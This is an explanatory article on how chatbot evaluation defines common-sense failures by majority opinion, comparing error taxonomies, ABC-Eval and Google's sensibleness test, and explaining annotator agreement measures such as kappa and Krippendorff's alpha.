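# Common-Sense Failures in Chatbots and Majority Opinion as the Standard for Acceptable Replies

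## Background: chatbots, common sense and the people who rate replies

A dialogue system, or chatbot, is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Some chatbot replies strike nearly everyone as odd, foolish or unsafe, and researchers who want to count them need a rule for recognising them. Under one common rule, a reply fails when the great majority of people would say that it makes no sense or is unacceptable, given what everyone ought to know.

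*Integrated taxonomy of errors in chat-oriented dialogue systems* (Higashinaka, Araki and colleagues, 2021) sorts chatbot errors into types, one of which is lack of common sense. In one example of this type, a user asks in Japanese whether the system wants to talk about heat stroke, and the system answers, "Heat stroke is good, isn't it?" The reply is grammatical, stays on the user's topic and insults nobody, but it calls heat stroke good without giving a reason, when practically everyone knows that heat stroke is dangerous.

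A generous reader could accept the sentence, at least in English, by taking "good" to mean "a good thing to talk about". Most people presumably won't read it that way, but the words allow it, so the verdict already depends on a guess about how people in general would understand the sentence.

### From rules to language models

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems*, distinguish task-oriented dialogue systems, which help users book a flight or set an alarm, from chatbots, which imitate the longer, looser conversations people have with one another. Modern products do both, and the narrow use of "chatbot" is fading. For example, *Lighthouse* (2026), a paper on an assistant for exploring civil rights archives, applies the word to any software that interacts with users through natural-language dialogue. The word dates from the early 1990s, but Skantze and Doğruöz (2023),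 in *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots*, found it in the titles of very few computer science publications before 2015 and in almost 300 in 2022 alone.

The best-known early chatbot is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum built in 1966. It worked by matching patterns. One rule turned "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you", and the word "everybody" triggered the question "Who in particular are you thinking of?" When no keyword matched, the program gave a reply like "Please go on". ELIZA had no common sense, so Weizenbaum gave it the part of a psychotherapist, one of the few conversational roles in which people wouldn't notice. Jurafsky and Martin explain that if a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient doesn't conclude that the therapist has never heard of boats.

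In the 2010s researchers began to train neural networks on records of human conversation. One part of such a network encoded the conversation so far and another produced the next turn, without hand-written rules. Large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of text from enormous collections of writing, have since replaced these systems. Without further training, these models reproduce ordinary language use, including its falsehoods and abuse, so developers tune them on human judgements. In the most influential method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two candidate replies, and training pushes the model towards the kind of reply they prefer. Skantze and Doğruöz point out that this makes the chatbot's behaviour specific to the instructions the human raters received. People's opinions of replies are therefore used both to train chatbots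 and to evaluate the finished product.

The chatbots that Higashinaka and colleagues studied predate ChatGPT, and a current model would be unlikely to praise heat stroke. But the evaluation form in *MEDAL* (2025), a project on judging chatbot conversations in several languages, still has a yes-or-no entry for replies that lack common sense, separate from the entries for unsafe, irrelevant and nonfactual replies.

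### Two senses of common sense

"Common sense" can mean the everyday facts that people expect every adult to know, such as that lemons are sour or that ice melts. Researchers in artificial intelligence usually use the phrase this way. In daily speech it more often means sound judgement about what a situation calls for.

The heat-stroke reply shows a lack of knowledge, but a chatbot can also show poor judgement. For example, a user who feels dizzy after an hour's run in July might ask whether to do the last two miles, and the chatbot might list the symptoms of heat stroke correctly and then recommend finishing the run. Most people would call that advice senseless even if every fact in the reply were true. If a form has a single entry for "lacks common sense", annotators will use it for both kinds of failure, and they will have to decide whether the second kind belongs there or under "unsafe".

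Such replies are jarring partly because they contradict what speakers take for granted and leave unsaid. The psychologist Herbert Clark, whose theory Skantze and Doğruöz apply to chatbots, used the term "common ground" for the knowledge, beliefs and suppositions that two speakers share. Personal common ground comes from experiences they have had together, while communal common ground comes from belonging to the same nation, profession or religion, or simply from being human. Speakers rely on common ground to save effort, so they don't begin a chat about heat stroke by establishing that it is harmful.

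Users extend this expectation to machines. People who typed to ELIZA became deeply involved with it, and some asked Weizenbaum to leave the room. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that users ascribed human-like qualities even to such a simple program. Jurafsky and Martin cite research by Reeves and Nass showing that people interpret a computer's utterances as they would a person's, even though they know they are talking to a computer. If that is right, users will assume that a chatbot knows what everyone knows and interpret its replies on that basis.

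Clark's account also raises a problem for using common sense as a standard. On his view, much common ground belongs to particular communities, including norms and the customary way of doing things in a restaurant or a school. Common sense would have to be the part that nearly all communities hold, and its size remains an empirical question.

### Why people do the rating

A program that does sums or plays chess is easy to evaluate because a sum has a correct answer and a chess game has a result. Open conversation has no answer key, and *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) showed that scoring chatbots as if it had one works badly. At the time, many researchers used tools from machine translation such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a reply shares with a reference reply written by a person. In one of the paper's examples, a speaker suggests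 going to see a movie. The reference reply declines and proposes something active, while the chatbot's reply accepts with enthusiasm and mentions a film about Turing. Both replies are reasonable, but BLEU gives the chatbot zero because they have no words in common.

Liu and colleagues then used rank correlation to compare several automatic scores with human ratings. Rank correlation is 1 when two sets of scores put the replies in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. On casual conversations from Twitter, the automatic scores had correlations with the human ratings of between 0.12 and 0.36. On technical support conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, none of the correlations could be distinguished from zero. When the researchers split the human judges at random into two groups, the two groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95. So the human ratings reflected fairly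 stable judgments, which the word-matching scores mostly failed to capture.

*Modeling the One-to-Many Property in Open-Domain Dialogue with LLMs* (Lee, Lee and Gan, 2025) gives the problem its current name, the one-to-many property, meaning that one context has many appropriate replies. In a conversation from the paper's data, a couple is planning a wedding, and one of them starts to say that the airline is offering discount tickets on a honeymoon package. Five language models filled in the destination as the Maldives, Japan, Fiji, Bali and Hawaii. A rater would have no basis for marking one of these correct and the rest wrong.

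People can recognize a wrong reply without a list of correct ones. If a chatbot offered a honeymoon package in an airline's lost-luggage office, nobody would need a list of approved destinations to see the mistake. Majority opinion is an attractive standard for open conversation because people can tell an acceptable reply from an unacceptable one without knowing the right one, even in conversations that no test designer foresaw. In *Dialogue Systems Engineering*, Nakano, Takeuchi and colleagues (2025) give much the same reason for using human testers, since users can type anything and a conversation runs over many turns. They also note that testing with people is slow and expensive, and that people behave differently in a test than when they want something from the system.

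Automatic scoring has improved a great deal since 2016, but researchers still check it against human ratings. In the competition that *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) describes, teams submitted programs for scoring conversations, and the organisers ranked the programs by how well their scores correlated with human annotations. This treats human ratings as a reference measurement, though they may not be reliable enough for that role. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) describes human evaluation as the supposed gold standard for dialogue quality, but also as highly sensitive to task design and the wording of instructions.

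### Annotators and majority labels

Annotators, also called raters, judge chatbots' replies. They may be volunteers or experts, but very often they are workers whom researchers hire online for small tasks. An annotator reads written instructions, usually with examples, then reads a conversation and labels a reply or the whole exchange. Jurafsky and Martin distinguish participant evaluation, in which the person who chatted with the system rates it, from observer evaluation, in which someone else reads the transcript afterwards. In one participant evaluation they describe, people chatted for six turns and then answered questions on eight qualities. One question asked how often their partner had said something that did not make sense, on a four-step scale. Observers may label every turn or simply pick the better of two conversations. An advantage of observer evaluation is that many people can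 judge the same reply.

Annotators seldom all agree, so researchers need a rule for combining their labels. The simplest is to use the majority label, the one that more than half of a reply's annotators chose. For the data behind the heat-stroke paper, 30 annotators, an unusually large number, marked each reply as causing a breakdown in the conversation, possibly causing one, or causing none. Higashinaka and colleagues then kept the replies that at least 15 annotators had put in either of the first two categories, which gave them 599 inappropriate replies from 80 conversations. They describe this cut-off as more than half, but 15 out of 30 is exactly half, so a few replies may have been included on a tied vote.

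A majority label is convenient because it classes every reply as either acceptable or unacceptable, but it doesn't record how close the vote was. A reply that 16 of 30 people reject gets the same label as one that all 30 reject. Close votes are common even when raters read carefully. *GrowLoop* (2026), which had a fixed panel of experts rate chatbot replies, reports that the panel was unanimous on only about half of them. For instance, one annotator might find a brief reply cold, while another thinks it properly respects the user's privacy. The paper's remedy is to require a match with the human verdict only where the panel's judgements are consistent, and to accept any judgement within the range of reasonable opinion elsewhere.

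### Measuring agreement

Before trusting a set of labels, researchers want to know how far the annotators agree. The obvious measure is the share of replies on which they chose the same label, but this flatters them, because people who label at random will also agree some of the time. Kappa, the most familiar agreement statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

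Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, each mark ten replies as sensible or not sensible. They accept the same seven replies and reject the same one. Ana rejects only the first of the remaining two, and Ben rejects only the second. They agree on eight of the ten replies, so observed agreement is 0.8.

Ana and Ben each accept eight replies in ten. If they had assigned labels randomly at those rates without reading the replies, both would accept a given reply with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both would reject it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68. Since their observed agreement is 0.8, kappa is (0.8 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. Their agreement exceeded chance by a little over a third of the maximum possible 0.32.

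If half of the replies are bad instead, Ana and Ben might both accept four, both reject four, and split over the last two as before. They still agree on eight out of ten, but chance agreement falls to 0.5 and kappa rises to 0.6. The same raw agreement means less when one label is much more common than the other. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give an extreme example in which 95% of the items belong to one category. Two annotators who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of the items, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance. Common-sense failures are hopefully a small minority of a chatbot's replies, in which case raw percentages are misleading for the same reason.

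A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would give, and a negative value means less than that (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025, *Measuring agreement among several raters*). Cohen's kappa handles only two annotators. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups by counting pairs of annotators who agree. Pairwise agreement can be low even when the majority is clear. If 20 of 30 annotators reject a reply, only 235 of the 435 possible pairs agree, or 54%.

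Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement among raters, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning agreement no better than chance. It is calculated from disagreement rather than agreement. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021) lists its practical advantages, which are that it works with any number of observers, many kinds of scale, and data with gaps. Such gaps occur when each hired worker labels only some of the replies. For ratings from 1 to 5, alpha can treat a 4 against a 5 as a milder disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

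None of these numbers can establish that the annotators are right. Artstein and Poesio warn that two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. This is of little concern in the heat-stroke example, where medical evidence supports the majority. Most replies are less clear-cut, and judging them depends largely on questions that we can skip in that example. What must a reply contradict to fail, and how large must the majority against it be? Do people share as much common sense as they suppose? When most annotators reject a reply, do their votes make it wrong, or are they only evidence, possibly bad evidence, that it is wrong? Who was never asked, and who was asked but outvoted? And since developers now train chatbots on judgements of this kind, what do the chatbots learn from them besides common sense?

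## What counts as a common-sense failure

Two research groups label chatbot replies using definitions of common-sense failure based on what most people think. One definition is in the error taxonomy that contains the heat-stroke reply, and the other is in ABC-Eval, a method in which annotators check each of a chatbot's replies for specific faults. The definitions differ in what most people must have an opinion about, so the same reply can fail under one and pass under the other.

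### Majority opinion in the integrated taxonomy

Higashinaka and colleagues made their taxonomy by merging two earlier ones. *Towards Taxonomy of Errors in Chat-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Higashinaka, Funakoshi and colleagues, 2015) derived the first from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of cooperative conversation. Grice held that cooperative speakers, roughly, say enough but not too much (quantity), tell the truth (quality), keep to the point (relevance) and speak clearly (manner). The researchers treated a breach of each maxim at each of four scopes as a possible type of error: the single utterance, the response to the previous turn, the wider context of the conversation, and the environment outside it. They then dropped the impossible combinations (a sentence on its own can't be irrelevant) and added faults they had seen in real systems. This gave 16 types, with lack of common sense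 among those under "environment".

The second taxonomy is based on over 1,500 comments in which dialogue-system researchers described what was wrong with particular replies. A clustering algorithm grouped similar comments and determined the number of groups from the data. It found 17, and the researchers named one of them "violation of common sense". Two different methods therefore produced this category, although the commenters were specialists and may already have had such categories in mind.

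Both taxonomies had weaknesses. Annotators often disagreed when they applied the Gricean types to chatbots, perhaps because Grice was describing people who take part in the conversation, which the chatbots often failed to do. The clusters reflected the faults of chatbots at the time and might not fit later ones. The merged taxonomy keeps the four scopes, renames the last one "society" and divides each into violations of form and violations of content. A reply violates form when it breaks a convention of language or conversation, for example by ignoring a question, and violates content when it follows the conventions but still goes wrong.

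| Scope | Violations of form | Violations of content |
|---|---|---|
| Utterance | Uninterpretable; grammatical error | Semantic error; wrong information |
| Response | Ignoring a question, a request, a proposal or a greeting | Ignoring an expectation |
| Context | Unclear intention; topic transition error; lack of information | Self-contradiction; contradiction of the user; repetition |
| Society | Lack of sociality | Lack of common sense |

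A reply lacks common sense if it asserts something that differs from majority opinion "without any grounds", or if it asserts the opposite of what the great majority believe to be true.

The first condition concerns opinions, needs only a majority, and excuses a reply that has grounds. The second concerns beliefs about what is true and needs a great majority, but it makes no exception for reasons, so it can catch replies with bad ones. If the chatbot had said that heat stroke is good because it gets you a day off work, the reply would have a ground of sorts, and the first condition would no longer apply. The second still would, because almost everyone believes that heat stroke is bad for you.

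Unfortunately, the second condition also counts against good replies. In a group of 23 people, it is more likely than not that two share a birthday, which most people find hard to believe. If the great majority believe the opposite, a chatbot that states the fact and shows the arithmetic lacks common sense under this condition. An annotator who followed the arithmetic presumably wouldn't mark the reply as an error, but the definition as worded has no exception for it.

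The phrase "without any grounds" also doesn't specify whether the grounds must be in the reply itself or can be in an earlier turn. If the user and the chatbot have been inventing misfortunes for the villain of a comic novel, "Heat stroke is good, isn't it?" is a reasonable suggestion. An annotator who reads only the last two turns will miss this context.

### The vast majority in ABC-Eval

*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) introduced ABC-Eval, short for Annotation of Behaviors in Chat Evaluation. An annotator reads a conversation and decides whether each chatbot reply shows a certain behaviour. The researchers took many of their 16 behaviours from the integrated taxonomy, but rewrote the definitions and divided the work into eight tasks. One of these tasks covers only contradictions of common sense.

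The paper defines the label briefly, as misunderstanding or contradicting common knowledge. Finch, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, give a fuller version in an appendix. The judge has to decide whether "a vast majority of people would agree that the response doesn't make sense" for one of these reasons:

- It contradicts common knowledge.
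- It makes unfounded assumptions.
- It is highly illogical or contradicts itself.
- It asks a question whose answer is already obvious.

A reply doesn't count as a common-sense failure if it fails to make sense only because it is off-topic or has no clear meaning. Finch, Paek and Choi wrote this version of the rule for ChatGPT by revising the human annotators' instructions until the program made fewer mistakes on practice conversations. The annotators may have read a slightly different version.

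Finch, Paek and Choi count much more as a common-sense failure than the taxonomy does. In one conversation, a user says they have no trip planned but might go somewhere soon, and the chatbot assures them that they'll love it and wishes them a wonderful trip. Finch, Paek and Choi regard this as a failure of common sense. The chatbot assumed a trip that doesn't exist, but it didn't deny anything that people generally believe, so in the taxonomy the reply would fit better under contradicting the user. In another conversation, a user mentions having a younger brother, and the chatbot later asks whether the user is older than the brother. The paper gives this as an example of repetition, but it also seems to fit the entry for questions with obvious answers. The taxonomy's definition can't apply to this question, because the chatbot asserts nothing.

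The two definitions also rely on majority opinions about different things. The taxonomy compares a reply with what most people think about its subject, such as heat stroke, while ABC-Eval uses what most people think of the reply itself. Suppose that 60% of people prefer summer to winter, and a chatbot remarks that winter is better without saying why. Read literally, the taxonomy's first condition makes this a common-sense failure, because the remark differs from majority opinion and comes without grounds. Yet almost everyone who prefers summer would agree that the remark makes sense, so it passes ABC-Eval. People who use the taxonomy presumably don't apply it this literally, since much ordinary small talk would then fail.

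Neither group puts a number on "great" or "vast", but the size of the majority matters. If a bare majority is enough, a chatbot could fail for expressing a view that four people in ten share. If the rule requires nine in ten, only replies that hardly anyone would defend count as failures. In practice, nobody measures the majority. A single annotator labelled most of the ABC-Eval conversations for each behaviour, and had to guess what the "vast majority" would think.

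### Errors that look similar

Common-sense failures are easy to confuse with wrong information. The taxonomy's example of wrong information is a reply that describes Bob Dylan as a member of the Beatles. A sensible adult might not know that this is false, but would know that heat stroke is harmful. ABC-Eval makes the same distinction, with separate labels for errors of encyclopedic or expert knowledge and errors of common knowledge. When a chatbot told a student that their dorm was the largest in Chicago, ChatGPT marked the reply as contradicting common sense. Finch, Paek and Choi count this as a mistake by ChatGPT, because facts about dorms are too obscure to be common knowledge.

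Students in a study by Finch and colleagues seem to have minded a chatbot's lack of common sense more than its lack of factual knowledge. The researchers tested how well each label predicted the students' ratings of their own conversations with chatbots. Common-sense contradictions were among the strongest predictors, while the labels for factual knowledge, including the one for incorrect facts, generally predicted the ratings poorly.

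In a self-contradiction, the reply conflicts with something the chatbot has already said. One chatbot told a user that it had just joined a company in Nagoya, then said it was a housewife when the user asked what kind of job it was. Either statement would be fine alone. Noticing a self-contradiction can still take common sense. Another chatbot said that it hadn't heard of a certain singer, then called her latest album amazing in its next turn. These statements conflict only because people normally can't admire music they have never heard. In ABC-Eval, a reply that contradicts itself within a single turn can be labeled both a self-contradiction and a common-sense failure, because it fits both definitions.

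Irrelevant replies usually make sense on their own but come at the wrong moment. In an example from the taxonomy, a user is recalling how hard but enjoyable it was to play the clarinet when the chatbot asks what bread they like, which would be a normal question in a conversation about food.

Offensive replies are harder to separate from common-sense failures, because the rule for them also appeals to majority opinion. In one of the taxonomy's examples, a user mentions a trip to a certain country and the chatbot replies that people there are foolish. Higashinaka and colleagues class this as a lack of sociality, which covers insults and hate speech. They reserve lack of common sense for content that is generally unacceptable but not intended to offend. In ABC-Eval, annotators who are unsure whether a reply is antisocial ask whether most people would find it shockingly inappropriate in its context.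 "Most people" is a lower bar than "a vast majority", though it is unclear whether the researchers intended the difference. If a user says that pizza is the best food and the chatbot answers, "You're crazy", annotators should not mark the reply as antisocial under the instructions, because its most likely function is to express an opinion about pizza.

### Hard cases

*Learning From Free-Text Human Feedback* (Petrak, Moosavi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates lack of common sense with a chatbot that says it likes to eat chicken raw. The user is appalled and says that you have to cook it first. Most people would side with the user, but the chatbot's error isn't obvious, because it only expressed a taste, and plenty of harmless tastes are unusual. The reply is alarming because nearly everyone knows that raw chicken can make you ill, and the chatbot seems to lack that knowledge. Under ABC-Eval,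 the reply clearly counts as a contradiction of common knowledge. It meets the taxonomy's second condition only if "I like it" implies that raw chicken is fine to eat.

Giving a reason could change whether a reply counts as a common-sense failure. Some restaurants in southern Japan serve raw chicken, so a chatbot that claimed to have acquired the taste in Kagoshima would be giving some grounds for its reply. Fewer people would then call the reply senseless, although the health risk would be the same. But Petrak and colleagues leave out the wording about grounds and summarise the category as content that differs from majority opinion, so under their version the chatbot's explanation would make no difference.

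This omission matters more for unpopular opinions. Suppose a chatbot argues that couples should marry without guests, because guest lists start family quarrels and the money would be better spent on a flat. Most people would disagree, but the reply is acceptable under the original definition because it gives reasons and the question isn't one on which nearly everybody shares a belief about what is true. Under the shortened definition it fails, as would every other minority opinion, however well the chatbot argued for it. Under ABC-Eval's definition it is acceptable with or without the reasons, since people who want a big wedding can still see the sense in a small one. ABC-Eval's wording seems clearly better here, because people can disagree with a reply without finding it senseless.

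Jokes raise a different problem. Suppose a user complains about the heat and the chatbot says it is moving into the fridge until September. Neither definition mentions humour, but both allow for it. The taxonomy applies to assertions, and a person who makes a joke isn't asserting anything. Under ABC-Eval, people who get the joke will say the reply makes sense. But it is hard to tell a joke from a blunder. We would assume a friend was joking, but a chatbot that has just recommended soup as a swimsuit material may have blundered again in saying the same words. The annotator's verdict may therefore depend on how competent the chatbot has seemed so far.

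Some chatbots talk as if they had a human life. In a pilot conversation for ABC-Eval, a chatbot told a student that it hadn't been to church in a long time, and in its next reply that it had probably never been to a church service in its life. Everyone knows that programs don't go to church, so a strict annotator could reject both statements. ABC-Eval labels replies about the chatbot's life or experiences "life info", which isn't an error label, and its test for incorrect facts exempts personal information about the speaker. Annotators therefore accept that the chatbot speaks as a person, and the only fault is that the second statement contradicts the first. In the example of the housewife from Nagoya, Higashinaka and colleagues likewise object to the change of story, not to the idea of a chatbot with a job.

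That convention suited chatbots designed to make small talk like a person. If an assistant introduced itself as an AI and then mentioned going to church, many people would probably find the claim absurd or dishonest. Whether a reply violates common sense therefore depends on what people think the chatbot is.

### Why the reported rates differ

The two schemes have produced very different figures. In the 2021 study, lack of common sense made up 0.1% to 2.5% of the error labels, depending on the chatbot. Finch and colleagues found common-sense violations in about 15% to 20% of replies.

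These percentages are based on different totals, and adjusting for that widens the gap. Higashinaka and colleagues assigned error types only to replies that annotators had already flagged as inappropriate. Suppose annotators flag 40 of a chatbot's 100 replies and each flagged reply gets one label. If 2.5% of those labels are for common-sense errors, then one of the 100 replies has that label.

We can also convert in the other direction, by calculating common-sense failures as a share of error labels. Finch, Paek and Choi report counts of human labels for 1,634 replies from the ABC-Eval conversations. The counts for the eight kinds of fault they list add up to 1,498. Common-sense failures account for 333 of these, or 22%, which is still about nine times the highest figure in the 2021 study.

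Part of the difference comes from how many annotators had to flag a reply. For three of the five chatbots in the 2021 study, a reply could be labelled an error only if at least half of the 30 annotators flagged it. In ABC-Eval, one annotator's vote is enough. Two annotators separately labelled each of the 1,634 replies and disagreed about common sense on roughly 18% of them, which implies that both marked only about 185 as common-sense failures. Counting only those would cut the rate from 20% to 11%.

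The definitions probably account for more of the gap. The taxonomy has separate types for many replies that an ABC-Eval annotator could call senseless. "I am good at raining", for example, is a semantic error in the taxonomy. Wrong information made up 56.5% of the labels for the chatbot with the lowest rate of common-sense errors, 0.1%. Higashinaka and colleagues also report that once annotators had "wrong information" as an option, they agreed much more on replies that might otherwise have been labelled as lack of common sense or one of two other types. So the taxonomy may include some of the missing common-sense failures under other names.

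*Soda-Eval* (2024), a set of conversations in which GPT-4 labelled the faults, separates common-sense problems from assumption problems. In a random sample of 200 examples, 8% had a common-sense problem and 9% had an assumption problem. ABC-Eval counts unfounded assumptions as failures of common sense, so under its definition the rate could rise to as much as 17%.

*Towards Automated Error Discovery* (2025) also offers a hint that much of what ABC-Eval annotators mark is bad reasoning, with no unpopular belief involved. In the study, a language model read conversations with a given type of error and wrote its own name and definition for that type. It named ABC-Eval's common-sense contradictions "inconsistent reasoning". The data set was small, however, and a model's choice of name is weak evidence.

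The chatbots also differed. Three of the five in the 2021 study were older systems that often ignored questions or said things for no apparent reason. A chatbot that answers "What do you eat?" with "I like sports" has a more basic problem than a lack of common sense. In the ABC-Eval study, fewer than 1% of replies were hard to interpret and most were relevant, so there were more replies in which subtler faults could appear. But the 2021 study also included a Japanese version of BlenderBot, from the same family as two of the four ABC-Eval chatbots, and lack of common sense made up only 1.4% of its error labels. That figure comes from ten conversations and two expert annotators, so a couple more or fewer labels would change it considerably. Still, it suggests that better chatbots are not the main explanation.

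Finch and colleagues chose these chatbots in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, so the 15% to 20% rate can't be assumed to hold for current models. *MEDAL*, which applies some of ABC-Eval's labels to eight newer language models of small to medium size, suggests much lower rates. It singles out nonfactual information as the fault that even the stronger models still struggle with, and the best model produced it in only 2.7% of its conversations. The comparison is loose because *MEDAL* counts conversations instead of replies and defines a lack of common sense as poor reasoning or contradicting widely known everyday knowledge, without mentioning a majority. GPT-4.1 assigned the labels, and *MEDAL* acknowledges that it probably flags too many conversations overall while missing some that have real problems.

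## How annotators judge a reply and how far they agree

Two teams can use the same definition of a common-sense failure and still report different failure rates, because the rate also depends on how many people judge each reply and how the researchers combine their judgments into one label.

### Google's sensibleness test

Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues at Google (2020) introduced Meena, a neural chatbot trained on social media conversations, in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*. To compare it with its rivals, they collected replies from Meena and some of the other chatbots to 1,477 short openings of one to three turns, such as "Do you like cats?" Five crowd workers judged each reply, with instructions to use common sense and decide whether it was completely reasonable in context. If anything seemed "off", whether confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong, they had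 to answer that the reply did not make sense. A chatbot's sensibleness is the share of its replies judged to make sense. In a freer version of the test, workers chatted with a bot about anything they liked for 14 to 28 turns and labelled each of its replies.

The test is strict, since a single doubt is enough to fail a reply. It is also broad, because the same label covers irrelevance, self-contradiction and wrong facts, which ABC-Eval treats separately. If a chatbot scores 80% for sensibleness, the fifth of its replies that failed can therefore include some that don't violate common sense. Some failed replies do violate it. When a user described a black bird flying around inside an empty office, Meena asked whether the office was big and then whether it was indoors or outdoors. But workers also rejected some replies written by people, who scored 94% on the fixed openings and 97% in free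 conversation. The researchers attributed these failures to misunderstandings, missed jokes and a lack of shared background.

On the fixed openings, workers agreed 76% of the time on whether Meena's replies made sense, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42. In free conversations with XiaoIce, a Mandarin-speaking chatbot, agreement was 77%, but alpha was 0.54. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, which was lower for XiaoIce because only 45% of its replies made sense, whereas most of Meena's did.

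The gap between raw agreement and alpha is wider in a Korean version of the test. *Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models* (Bae, Kwak and colleagues, 2022) applied this version to a chatbot that telephones elderly people who live alone. Raw agreement was higher than for Meena, at 85.2%, but alpha was about the same, at 0.41. By majority vote, five workers passed 94% of the chatbot's replies and 95.5% of the replies from people playing the same role. Because these scores are so close, the test can hardly measure any further improvement.

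Dull replies also score well on sensibleness, because a reply that asserts nothing has little chance of being wrong. Adiwardana and colleagues demonstrated this by building GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers rated 70% of its replies sensible, against 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot that attempts conversation.

The researchers therefore asked workers who called a reply sensible whether it was also specific to the context. If someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" is sensible but would fit dozens of other remarks, while a reply about Roger Federer is specific. Workers rated none of GenericBot's replies specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's. Averaging the percentages for sensibleness and specificity gives GenericBot 35% and DialoGPT 51%, which puts them in the order most people would expect. The specificity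 label is less reliable, since workers agreed on it only 66% of the time, with an alpha of 0.30.

The extra question corrects the average, but sensibleness on its own still favours a noncommittal chatbot. So does any count of common-sense failures, which a developer could lower just by making the chatbot evasive.

### Thirty votes on a faltering conversation

The heat-stroke paper's 30 votes per reply came from the Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge, a series of competitions that began in 2015. Teams submitted programs to detect where a chat goes wrong. The annotators who supplied the reference labels judged whether the conversation could continue, not whether a reply made sense. *ChatChecker* (2025), a framework for testing chatbots, explains the three labels: the conversation is easy to continue after a reply with no breakdown, difficult to continue smoothly after a possible breakdown,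 and difficult to continue at all after a breakdown.

The organisers scored the programs against both the majority label and the full split of votes. The Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge's *getting started* page gives an example split of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. With 30 annotators, that would be 3 votes for no breakdown, 6 for a possible breakdown and 21 for a breakdown. A program that predicted "breakdown" with complete certainty would get the label right but lose marks on the split.

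Annotators often chose the middle label, "possible breakdown". *RSL19BD at DBDC4* (2019), a paper by one of the competing teams, lists average vote shares for several chatbots. For the five whose figures it gives in full, the middle label received between 26% and 31% of the votes. These averages cover many replies, so they can't show how far annotators disagreed on any one reply, but they do show how much the results depend on how the middle votes are counted. For the chatbot called DIT, 44% of the votes were for a breakdown and 30% for a possible one. If the middle votes count against the chatbot, 74% of all votes are negative. Otherwise, fewer than half are negative.

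Higashinaka and colleagues counted possible breakdowns against the chatbot, as well as definite ones. Suppose 14 annotators see no breakdown in a reply, 8 see a possible one and 8 see a definite one. The reply counts as inappropriate because 16 of the 30 annotators saw a possible or definite breakdown. It would have been acceptable under a rule that used the most common label, which is "no breakdown".

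Researchers still treat these votes as the correct answers. *ChatChecker* tests its detector on data from the fifth challenge. *Detect, Explain, Escalate* (2025) uses the same data, with 15 to 30 annotators per turn, to test how well language models monitor conversations.

### Agreeing that a reply is wrong but not why

Higashinaka and colleagues tested their taxonomy on 599 replies that annotators had already rejected. Two experts in language annotation and ten crowd workers labeled the error in each reply, choosing one or more of the taxonomy's 17 types. The researchers adapted Fleiss' kappa to give partial credit when two people's choices overlapped. Kappa was 0.567 for the experts and 0.488 for the crowd workers.

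It would be natural to conclude that experts are more reliable, but the same people also applied the two older taxonomies, and there the crowd workers agreed slightly more than the experts did. With the types derived from Grice's maxims, kappa was 0.206 for the crowd and 0.186 for the experts. With the types derived from researchers' comments, it was 0.427 and 0.362. The categories made a much larger difference than the expertise. Under the new taxonomy, at least half of the crowd workers agreed on the error types for 507 of the 599 replies, compared with 126 under the Gricean one. (The expert figures come from a single pair of people, so small differences mean little.)

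In one disputed case, a user denied having fallen off a Tetrapod, a concrete block used in sea defences, and the chatbot answered that watermelons don't grow on trees. Some annotators called this an abrupt change of topic. Others sensed some connection with the earlier talk of death and labelled the reply as having an unclear intention. The reply was clearly bad, but the disagreement over how to classify it lowered kappa.

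These kappas cover all 17 types together, so they don't measure how reliably people recognise a lack of common sense. That type made up at most 2.5% of the labels for any chatbot in the study, so annotators could have disagreed about nearly every case without changing the kappas much.

### Training and screening in ABC-Eval

Finch and colleagues put more effort into preparing annotators for ABC-Eval. In a first pilot, each person applied between four and nine labels at once, and alpha was only 0.18. The annotators complained that they had too much to keep in mind. The team then divided the work into smaller tasks of one to four labels, and alpha rose to 0.49. The second group also contained more graduates, which might have explained the rise, but alpha also rose among graduates alone, from 0.39 to 0.50.

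For the main study, 46 undergraduates held 400 conversations, 100 with each of four chatbots. Different people labelled the transcripts. Before labelling replies for common sense, annotators had to work through three practice conversations that the researchers had written to include typical and difficult cases. After each one, they saw every label on which they and the researchers disagreed, with an explanation. Anyone who made three or more mistakes on the third conversation could not do the task.

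The researchers tried three groups of annotators. Students mostly didn't take part, and few workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large marketplace for small online jobs, passed the tests. Only workers from SurgeHQ, a specialist annotation company, finished a trial batch within two weeks. They earned about $20 an hour, twice as much as the other groups, which may partly explain their success.

It is unclear whether the training itself helped. In a pilot with four undergraduates, alpha was 0.43 for everyone and 0.45 for those who passed, but the researchers say the pilot was too small to show whether the difference is meaningful.

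Screening also fits poorly with a definition based on majority opinion. It removes careless people, but also careful people whose idea of common sense differs from the researchers'. Those who remain will agree with one another more than the public would, partly because the researchers chose them for agreeing with the answer key. Screening is reasonable if the aim is to apply a written definition consistently, but it can bias the results if the aim is to find out what most people think.

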